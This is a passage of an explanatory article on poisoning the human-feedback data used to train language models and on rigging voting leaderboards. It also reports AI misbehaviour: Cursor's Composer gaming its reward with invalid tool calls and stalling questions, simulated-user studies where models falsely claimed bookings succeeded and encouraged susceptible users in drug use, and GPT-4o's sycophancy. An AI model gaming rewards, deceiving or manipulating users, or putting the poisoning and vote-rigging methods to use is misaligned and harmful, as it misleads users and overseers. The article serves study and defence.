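| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

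The researchers conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the two stages. But their budget adds percentages of two datasets of very different sizes. In fine-tuning, 0.5% is only about 22 examples. The preference data came from the same collection that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, where 1% is about 425 comparisons. By that count, the split attack used about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on DPO alone used about 640. Counting examples makes splitting look even better for the attacker, although the improvement from 92.8% to 100% is small.

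In RLHF, flipping 5% of the reward model's training comparisons or poisoning the fine-tuning stage had almost no effect when done alone. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

That result seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's finding that about 5% was enough. They had also left poisoned data in the fine-tuning stage, which might explain the difference, but they report that the attack worked without it. The figures for DPO differ too. Sanderson and colleagues got 92.8% compliance with 1.5% randomly chosen poison, while Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4% to 5% on data from the same collection. The two teams used different models, training settings and measures of harm. A threshold from one experiment can therefore be wrong by a factor of three for another that looks almost the same.

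Poisoning two stages strengthened the attack mainly when both used the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated separate attackers with different triggers, the trigger planted in fine-tuning had a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after RLHF. Independent attackers are unlikely to pick the same trigger by chance, so the main risk comes from one attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both datasets. Adding a clean DPO stage after poisoned fine-tuning prevented a poisoned reward model from reviving the backdoor.

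The operator of a training platform controls the whole process and would have little need to limit the amount of poisoned data, so it matters more whether the customer would notice. Platforms that share the work among many computers face a narrower version of the problem. Sanderson and colleagues cite work by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen in which untrusted computers on such a network poisoned a model by supplying some of the answers it learned from. That attack needed no false preference data, because automatic checks supplied the rewards.

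### Does the number matter, or the share?

Suppose a company trains on a million comparisons. If an attacker needs to supply 5% of them, that is 50,000 false comparisons. If 212 are enough regardless of the total, a small group could supply them in an afternoon. A limit on ratings per account would be a serious obstacle in the first case and a minor one in the second.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from a different kind of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, October 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor during pre-training in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. The backdoor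 was a simple one that made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Theoretical work on preference data seems to point the other way. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many false comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to make a model adopt a chosen pattern of behaviour. Its bounds for both RLHF and DPO depend on the size of that dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result as linear growth, so an attacker facing twice as much data needs about twice as many false comparisons.

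Yang, Xu and Lai's own analysis of label flipping helps explain why the two findings can both be right. They study a simplified form of DPO in which every comparison pushes the model's weights in some direction. Flipping a label changes the total push by a fixed amount, whatever the weights are at the time. To hold the model at the attacker's target, the flips have to cancel the push that the honest data would exert there, which gives a minimum:

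number of flips ≥ (total push of the honest data away from the target) / (largest change from one flip)

The attacker needs more false feedback as developers add honest comparisons that conflict with the attacker's target. Unrelated comparisons add little to the amount needed. In the worked example, the attacker needs three false comparisons for every honest one on the same question for the falsehood to win 75% of the time. If the company collects ten times as much honest feedback on that question, the number of false comparisons needed rises from 60 to 600, but it stays at 60 if the extra feedback is on other questions.

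The amount of false data an attacker needs therefore depends on how much honest data conflicts with the attacker's goal. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to control a model's behavior across all prompts, so much of the honest feedback is likely to conflict with that goal. Souly and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that clean text almost never contains, so adding more clean text added almost no conflicting examples.

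The direction in which each false label pushes the model's weights also matters. Yang, Xu and Lai show that 100 flipped labels can have 100 times the effect of one if they all push the same way, but at most about ten times the effect if they push in unrelated directions. An attacker therefore gets more from each false label by concentrating on one narrow aim. A trigger also helps, because the same pattern appears in every poisoned example.

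Yang, Xu and Lai also tested methods for finding the right labels to flip, but the tests can't show how many flips a harmful attack would need. The researchers first chose 7 labels out of 50, or 10 out of 401, and defined the target as whatever behaviour flipping them would produce. They then checked whether their methods could identify the chosen labels. This setup guaranteed that a successful attack existed, but it didn't require the target to be harmful.

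It is unclear whether Souly and colleagues' result extends to preference data. It might for a backdoor, by the argument above, since honest reviewers don't use the trigger. But Rando and Tramèr took their own experiments as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they used less poison but trained for twice as long, the model saw more poisoned prompts in total, yet the backdoor was weaker. However, a model probably learns less from seeing the same prompt twice than from seeing two different ones, and they did not test adding more honest data to a fixed amount of poison.

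*Best-of-Venom* offers a rough comparison because its two datasets differed so much in size. Poisoning 1% of the larger dataset produced a reward model that, 90% of the time, preferred the attacker's answer to one that people had originally chosen. Poisoning 4.6% of the smaller dataset produced a rate of 88%, so at first sight the poisoned share hardly mattered.

Before any poisoning, however, the reward model for the larger dataset already preferred the attacker's answers 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the smaller one. The 3,500 false comparisons in the larger dataset multiplied the odds of the reward model preferring the attacker's answer by about 5, while the 2,000 in the smaller one multiplied them by about 25. The smaller number of false comparisons, which made up a larger share of its dataset, therefore had a greater effect on the odds. The datasets also covered different kinds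 of questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A fixed number of poisoned examples might also be enough to corrupt the model at one stage of training without affecting the finished chatbot. The 90 examples that Sanderson and colleagues planted in fine-tuning worked very well until clean preference training suppressed their effect. Poisoned preference data enters later, so fewer remaining stages could weaken its effect, but in RLHF it can affect the chatbot only through the reward model.

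A direct test would be fairly simple but expensive. Researchers could add the same 200 false comparisons to datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million honest ones, train a model on each, and measure the backdoor. They would also need to run the test twice with a false claim that has no trigger, once with honest feedback on the same subject growing with the dataset and once with that feedback held fixed. None of the preference-data experiments described here included such a test, nor did the experiments with thumbs-up ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*.

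Until someone runs that test, a developer should not assume that a large dataset protects every subject in it. If a million honest comparisons include only five about a rare disease, and the model learns little about the disease from the rest, a few dozen false comparisons about it might outweigh those five.

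## What has happened in products that learn from their users?

No company has publicly confirmed that anyone deliberately poisoned the feedback of a large commercial chatbot. The best-documented failure, the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, involved no attack. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a company could remove false ratings from its data without telling anyone, and it might never notice a planted claim about an obscure subject.

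The closest thing to a confirmed attack dates from March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that anyone could talk to on Twitter and two messaging apps. In less than a day, it was posting praise for Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack" and said it had prepared for many types of abuse, according to CNN (2016).

Some of that abuse required no learning. Users found that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they wrote next. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Tay also picked up new language from its conversations, so it may have learned some of the abuse, but Microsoft's description of the attack doesn't separate what Tay learned from what it repeated. The difference matters because a company can switch off a repeat function in minutes but has to retrain or replace a model that has learned to be abusive.

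### The GPT‑4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

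OpenAI said the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose the primary reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while the ratings reward favours the flattering answer by 2 points. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, the frank answer comes out ahead:

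0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

If the ratings' share of the weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. It wins whenever the ratings have more than a third of the weight, so a developer close to that point could reverse what training rewards with a small adjustment. OpenAI has not published its real weights. The same arithmetic would apply to dishonest ratings.

OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs-up button caused the failure. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. To measure each contribution, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with one change left out at a time, and it did not publish such a comparison. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained the failure more simply, saying that the company had focused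 too much on short-term feedback. The later account is more complicated but probably more reliable, because OpenAI had spent more time investigating.

Before release, the model did well on fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly included sycophancy in the hands-on testing and had no release test that measured it, so it had to weigh a few testers' concerns against the favourable results. It released the model, which it later called the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

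The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it shares any bias in users' ratings. The testers' unease was useful because it was a different kind of judgment, made by people who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave.

The OpenAI incident shows that a model with a serious fault could pass the usual checks. It doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need to poison the feedback, because the bias OpenAI described comes from many users' preference for agreement. The quick discovery isn't very reassuring either. Millions of people could notice the flattery because it could appear in almost any conversation. Only the few people who asked about a rare disease would see a false claim about it, and most of them wouldn't know it was false.

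### New versions every few hours

Cursor, the code editor company, retrains its models on users' behaviour several times a day, far more often than OpenAI updated GPT‑4o.

It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. The model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

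0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This helps, since unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

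In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short because the training works best on data from the version being trained, and old data makes the model more likely to take a rewarded habit too far.

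In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they can add up when a company is able to repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To complete a task, it has to call tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed task with an invalid call never counted against the model. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

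The other trick was harder to spot because it looked polite. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Cursor noticed the behavior through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply.

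This second trick also complicates the A/B results. If a model avoids difficult edits, more of its remaining edits will probably survive, just as Tab's acceptance rate rose when it made fewer suggestions. The persistence figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edits the model attempted, which Cursor did not report alongside it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in this kind of training but is more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better, but in both of their examples the reward failed to capture this. Users also can't object to faults they don't notice. The laboratory attack on ratings described earlier worked best with insecure code. Code that runs properly but skips a security check may well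 stay in a project for years, and a system like Cursor's could count that as success.

### What speed changes for attackers and defenders

Cursor has not reported any attempt to manipulate its training, so we can only infer how rapid retraining would affect one. The most obvious advantage for an attacker is quick results. With a new version every five hours, an attacker could learn the same day whether an attempt had worked and adjust, instead of waiting months as they would with a model updated less often.

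Repeated training could also make a small effect grow, depending on how the developer limits drift. Suppose false feedback raises the odds of a bad behaviour by 20% in each round. If the developer penalises drift from the latest version, the increases multiply, and after 20 rounds, or little more than four days, the odds are about 38 times what they were. A behaviour that began in one answer in 1,000 would then appear in almost 4% of answers. If the developer always penalises drift from the same original version, the odds never rise more than 20% above their original level in the idealised formula given earlier. Cursor hasn't said which approach it uses, if either.

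Five hours of data will also contain much less honest feedback about a rare subject than six months would, so a short burst of false feedback could dominate the feedback on that subject for one round. The next round might undo the damage, but only if honest users encountered the fault and reacted to it. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These would learn from fewer people, so there would be fewer honest users to outweigh a dishonest one.

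Other features of the process make an attack harder. Implicit feedback takes more effort to fake than a thumbs-up click, because the attacker has to behave like a satisfied programmer. Cursor also says that its reward is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, so a handful of false sessions might have little effect among billions of tokens.

Frequent releases help a defender mainly by making mistakes easier to reverse and trace. If a fault appears between two versions released five hours apart, the company knows which few hours of feedback to examine, rather than having to search six months of it.

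But five hours leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing that produced the only warning about GPT‑4o. Most of the testing has to be automatic, and automatic tests may miss a gradual decline if they compare each version only with the one before. A test that allows losses of half a point could pass 20 versions in a row while the model lost 10 points in total. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, if the tests covered the behaviour that had changed.

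### Models that learn which users to exploit

A model can exploit users' judgment as well as flaws in the scoring rule, as happened in the experiments with simulated users mentioned earlier. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran them in 2024 with a process much like Cursor's, in which a model talks to users, receives ratings, trains on them and starts again. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* covers experiments with therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

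The main experiments used Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, which its developer had already trained for safety. The model behaved well at first in nearly all the settings, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, and the behaviour became more extreme. In the booking task, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

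In the therapy setting, the researchers varied how many users would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model encouraged those users in harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while giving the others suitable advice. The model received background information suggesting that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this description.

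Feedback from 98% of users could not override feedback from the susceptible 2% because the model could satisfy both groups by treating them differently. The features that identified susceptible users worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted one.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add examples from two public collections of safety-related preference data to the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse for sycophancy or toxicity than the original.

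The second remedy used another model, GPT‑4o‑mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that turned the removed conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking task, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started steering people away from booking, which is harder to recognise as dishonest.

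The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice tasks, it often missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. A plausible explanation is that users consistently gave higher ratings to the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, and the model extended that trend beyond the examples in its training data. If so, a developer can't make a set of ratings safe just by checking each conversation separately, because the model may learn harmful behavior from a pattern across many conversations.

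The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A reviewer who read this reasoning could be wrongly reassured. It isn't evidence of what the models intended, though, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

None of the users were real, and the researchers acknowledge that their advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less because only a small minority of users has to give ratings of this kind. Harmful behaviour also increased when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF could lead models to mislead human reviewers on factual and coding questions.

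Later evidence from products supports some of the laboratory findings. GPT‑4o became more flattering after an update that rewarded approval, and Composer's clarifying questions resemble the booking assistant's attempts to avoid a task it might fail. The most troubling laboratory finding was that models singled out particular users, which neither OpenAI nor Cursor reported in its own model. Ordinary monitoring would be most likely to miss this behavior, because averages over all users would barely change.

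Williams and colleagues suggest that users could train a model, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people who share their profile, though they did not test deliberate poisoning. An attacker might have little reason to make a model harmful only to themselves, so the greater danger would be a profile that many other people share.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Users' opinions also help decide which models look best. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that shows visitors answers to their prompt from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. The ranking can influence which models people choose and which companies attract investment, though votes do not directly change any model's weights. Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100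 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that people can't favour one on purpose. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple classifier could still tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model, because models have recognisable writing habits. The researchers then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who voted for that model whenever it appeared.

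| Change in the simulated ranking | Rigged votes | Prompts the attacker had to send |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the site chooses which models to compare. With 129 models and two per comparison, a given model appears about once in every 65 comparisons. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide than the number of votes to how much suspicious activity the site could detect.

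An attacker can waste fewer prompts by also voting on comparisons that don't include the chosen model. The Bradley–Terry formula fits all the scores together, so if a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the chosen model may overtake it.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a similar set of past votes. With 20,000 new comparisons, voting only when the chosen model appeared raised it by an average of four places, while voting in every comparison raised it by about ten. Even if the chosen model never appeared, it could rise five or six places. The abstract mentions gains from only hundreds of rigged votes, but the ten-place average required many more and assumed that the attacker could identify every model. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess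 their identities, the average gain was three to five places.

When the top models are nearly tied, very few votes can separate them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. That was two votes out of 57,477, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The result shows how close the race was, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do, because the researchers chose the most influential votes from the complete record and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. On MT-bench, a test with expert judges and carefully written prompts, changing the top-ranked model required removing 2.74%.

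### How well do the countermeasures work?

Without any defences, the main cost of the attack that Huang and colleagues studied would have been about $440 to build the classifier. But Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a filter for answers that revealed a model's name. The researchers reported the weakness to the site in August 2024 and worked with its developers on further protections, including user logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that screen out automated visitors.

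They also proposed ignoring repeated prompts or giving them less weight. An attacker would then have to prepare the classifier for new prompts, at an estimated $2.20 each. At that price, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first would cost about $450,000. A company promoting its own model might avoid this expense by adding a hidden statistical mark to the model's writing, which would let the company recognise that writing without a classifier.

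Looking for unusual voters is less dependable. Honest people tend to agree about which models are better, so an attacker who votes at random on models other than their target stands out. But the ranking is public, and the attacker can vote in line with it whenever the target isn't involved. Huang and colleagues found that the site could catch such an attacker by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for people whose votes matched the alterations, though this makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

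Min and colleagues also found that attackers who mixed in some ordinary votes were detected much less often and lost little of the gain. The researchers then tried discarding any vote that went strongly against the models' past results. Even at the strictest setting they tested, the best attack raised the chosen model by about seven places, compared with about ten at the loosest. Discarding surprising votes also has a drawback, because a model that has really improved will produce surprising results too.

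*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) describes a form of manipulation that needs no dishonest votes. An attacker can pick a subject or language in which the model they want to promote does unusually well, send many prompts of that kind and vote sincerely for the better answer. In the paper's simulation, extra comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. A check for dishonest voters would not detect this, because every vote would match other people's opinions of the same answers. Training on user ratings could have the same problem, since honest feedback on an unrepresentative set of questions may still mislead a developer.

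The researchers suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian prompts count no more than a few. Choosing the groups is hard. When the researchers selected prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content instead of language, they could still raise a model by as many as 14 places.

The people who submit models can also distort the ranking. They can make their own model look stronger by adding several copies of a model that usually loses to it but beats its rivals. This raised some models by up to 15 places, and combining it with selected prompts raised one by 45, although only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places. Weighting the results differently reduced the largest gain from copies alone to eight places, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

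These attacks used up to 10,000 added votes or comparisons, or about 10% of a dataset of roughly 100,000. Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena (2025), now called Arena, reported about 3 million votes across its platform. Arena's main text ranking alone now has more than 5 million, so the same attacks on it might take around 500,000 votes. Arena's rankings for coding and search are closer in size to the study's dataset, so they are easier targets.

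All these results come from simulations, partly because the researchers did not want to corrupt a ranking that people use. When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the site. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged its votes to win bets on the ranking. The claim remains unconfirmed, and the developers responded that the site has defences against such voting.

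## Can training be made to resist false feedback?

Developers can make training resist crude attacks, such as hundreds of ratings from one account or a reviewer who lies about everything. The defences that researchers have tested work much less well against someone who rates honestly most of the time and lies about one obscure subject. Most of these defences compare each rating with the rest, so they depend on most ratings being honest, which may not be true for an obscure subject.

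### Limits on accounts and the search for bad raters

A company can start by capping the number of ratings it accepts from each account. In the earlier example, 60 false comparisons against 20 honest ones raised a falsehood from 5% of answers to about 32%. Suppose the 60 came from two accounts and the company keeps only five from each. Ten false comparisons remain, and the same formula gives:

final odds = (1/19) × (10/20)² = 1/76

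The falsehood now appears in about 1.3% of answers, less often than before training, because the honest comparisons outnumber the false ones. But if the attacker had used twelve accounts and sent five false comparisons from each, the cap would not have removed any of them.

A cap therefore makes an attack harder but still possible. The attacker in this example needs 88 false comparisons to make the falsehood appear at least half the time, which takes 18 accounts with a cap of five, or 88 with a cap of one. A strict cap also discards honest feedback from the most active users, and any cap gives little protection on subjects that get little feedback. If the question had only two honest comparisons, ten false ones would still raise the falsehood to about 57% of answers. The company also has to apply the cap before it detaches ratings from user IDs, a step that Anthropic describes.

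A cap depends only on the number of ratings, not their content. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta looked for dishonest users by comparing each user's labels with everyone else's. Simulated users marked messages as safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learned from about 200 of these labels. In the main test, half the users were honest and the other half, the "trolls", reversed 80% of their labels.

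The researchers trained the classifier on part of the data, had it predict the labels in the rest, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every label. Their best method discarded all labels from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then discarded any remaining label that disagreed with its prediction.

| Defence | Error rate, no trolls | Error rate, trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Error rate, "gaslight" trolls |
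|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all the trolls' data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users worked less well than removing single labels, because the trolls told the truth a fifth of the time and the classifier had few labels to spare. The combined method came close to the best possible result, although only 54% of the data it removed was bad. When all users were honest, it lowered performance by one percentage point.

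The gaslight trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. None of the methods the researchers tried did better than no defence, and most did worse. This may be partly because nobody had labelled similar messages correctly, so the classifier had no evidence against the trolls' labels. Someone who rates false claims about a subject that nobody else rates would have the same advantage.

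Ju and colleagues also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Hired reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and a method that considered each user's other messages was better at finding the bad ones. This supports judging people by their whole record, but the method was tested on bad messages, not dishonest ratings. The laboratory error rates are also a poor guide to performance on a large chatbot, because trolls would probably make up far less than half of its users.

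A company that pays reviewers can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. The Meta team did this with its reviewers and discarded all the work of anyone who failed. Such questions catch careless people and habitual liars, but not a reviewer who lies only about one subject.

### Removing or reversing suspect comparisons

A company that doesn't know who sent a comparison can still judge the comparison itself. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters from research on image classifiers, where poisoned examples often stand apart from clean ones inside the model. In preference data with 5% poison, the poisoned examples mostly didn't stand apart, and the only groups made up mainly of poison had one to five examples each.

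Removing the 10% of comparisons that the model fitted worst also missed most of the poison. Removing the comparisons it fitted best caught about 60% of the poisoned examples that the researchers had chosen for their influence, but few of those they had chosen at random. An attacker could evade this filter by choosing examples at random, but would need more of them to have the same effect.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related content instead of anything unusual. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 16,384 features in a reward model, they selected 32 that GPT‑4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They used these features to score how much safer the preferred answer in each comparison was than the rejected one, then removed the comparisons with the lowest scores.

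Removing a selected 4% of about 102,000 comparisons raised the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Scores for ordinary chat did not fall. Removing more than 4% helped less, probably because it also discarded rare borderline cases needed for training.

These gains are modest, and they come from ordinary data with its usual errors. Shi and colleagues did not test the filter on deliberately poisoned data. A filter for safety would also miss a false claim about a share price, so the developer has to know what kind of falsehood to look for. An attacker could also use the ranking. When the researchers reversed the 0.5% of comparisons that did most to teach safety, the smaller model's score fell to 83.1, while reversing the same number at random did no harm.

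Once a filter marks a comparison as suspect, the developer can delete it or reverse it. Reversing does more good than deleting when the filter is right, and more harm when it is wrong. In the example with 60 false comparisons and 20 honest ones, the falsehood appears in 32% of answers. Deleting 30 of the false comparisons would reduce that to about 11%, and reversing them would reduce it to about 2%. If the filter instead marked 10 honest comparisons, deleting them would raise the rate to about 65%, and reversing them to about 72%. In Meta's main test, deletion had a lower error rate than reversal, 19% against 23%.

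A filter that learns from the same feedback may well make the second kind of mistake. Three-quarters of the comparisons on this question favour the falsehood, so a model trained on them could easily predict the falsehood and flag the honest comparisons. To avoid this, the developer needs comparisons that trusted staff have checked, including some on the subject under attack. Even an accurate filter can miss a harmful pattern that runs across many acceptable conversations, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

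### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Instead of finding the false labels, a developer can change the training method so that they matter less. The simplest approach assumes that a known share of labels, ε, is wrong at random. For each pair, DPO normally reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with the label. The corrected method reduces this instead:

[(1 − ε) × (loss with the label as given) − ε × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

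If the errors are random, the average of this quantity equals the loss that correct labels would have produced. But dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation in the data. The factor is 1.1 when 5% of labels are wrong and 2.5 when 30% are wrong, and it grows without limit as the share approaches half. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) cites Robust DPO, published in 2024, as a method that corrects for random flips.

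The correction can make matters slightly worse when false labels come from an attacker, because they are not random. With 10,000 honest comparisons on other questions, the 60 false ones are only 0.6% of the data, so the developer would set ε to 0.006. On the attacked question, 75% of comparisons favour the falsehood. The correction assumes the smaller side has more errors, so it raises the estimate to 75.3%.

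Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against deliberate attacks. Their earlier work on a simplified form of DPO had found that reversing a label changes the push on the model's weights by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers are and not on which one the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate how much damage a reversal would do without knowing whether anyone has reversed the label.

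The defence deletes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight. Whichever K labels the attacker reversed, those that survive deletion can change the average push by at most:

K × s / (N − K)

N is the total number of comparisons, and s is the largest possible effect of reversing any remaining comparisons. The limit is about 0.01 × s if 1% of labels may be false, and about 0.43 × s if 30% may be false. The full guarantee adds a second term for the honest information that the developer deletes.

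The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons and reversed 30% of them to make the test deliberately severe. They measured how much each model's behaviour differed from that of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. When they reversed the most influential comparisons, ordinary DPO scored 0.155, deletion 0.018 and the gentler version 0.064. This attack suits the defence unusually well, because deletion removes the same comparisons that the attack targets.

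Against an attack that pushed the model towards a chosen behaviour, the best version, which combined deletion with an extra penalty on drift, scored 0.118. A model with the same penalty but no deletion scored 0.130. For smaller attacks, the harm from deleting honest data could outweigh the benefit of deletion.

The defence also depends on a good guess for K. If the developer guesses too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and guessing too high means discarding more good data than necessary. Yang, Xu and Lai proved the guarantee only for simple models that score answers from a fixed list of features, and their main tests used such models. They have run only preliminary experiments with more complicated but still small models.

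### Learning whom to trust

Hosseini and colleagues train a reward model and a trust value for each rater at the same time. They add one number to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here t is the trust in rater k. When t is 1, this is the usual formula. When t is 0, the rater's choices are no better than coin tosses and have no effect on the rewards. When t is negative, the rater tends to choose the worse answer, so training uses the opposite of each choice, and a rater who is always wrong provides as much information as one who is always right.

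The researchers tested the method mainly on simulated robots. In one object-manipulation task, three of the four simulated raters were reliable and the fourth preferred the worse behaviour. A standard method that trusted all four equally almost never succeeded, while the new method succeeded about 85% of the time. In another task, with 500 comparisons, replacing a rater who answered at random with one who consistently lied raised the final score from 263 to 533.

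A rater who lies only some of the time is harder to learn from. In smaller tests without robots, a rater who lied a quarter or half of the time ended up with a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the method mostly ignored that rater's honest answers along with the lies.

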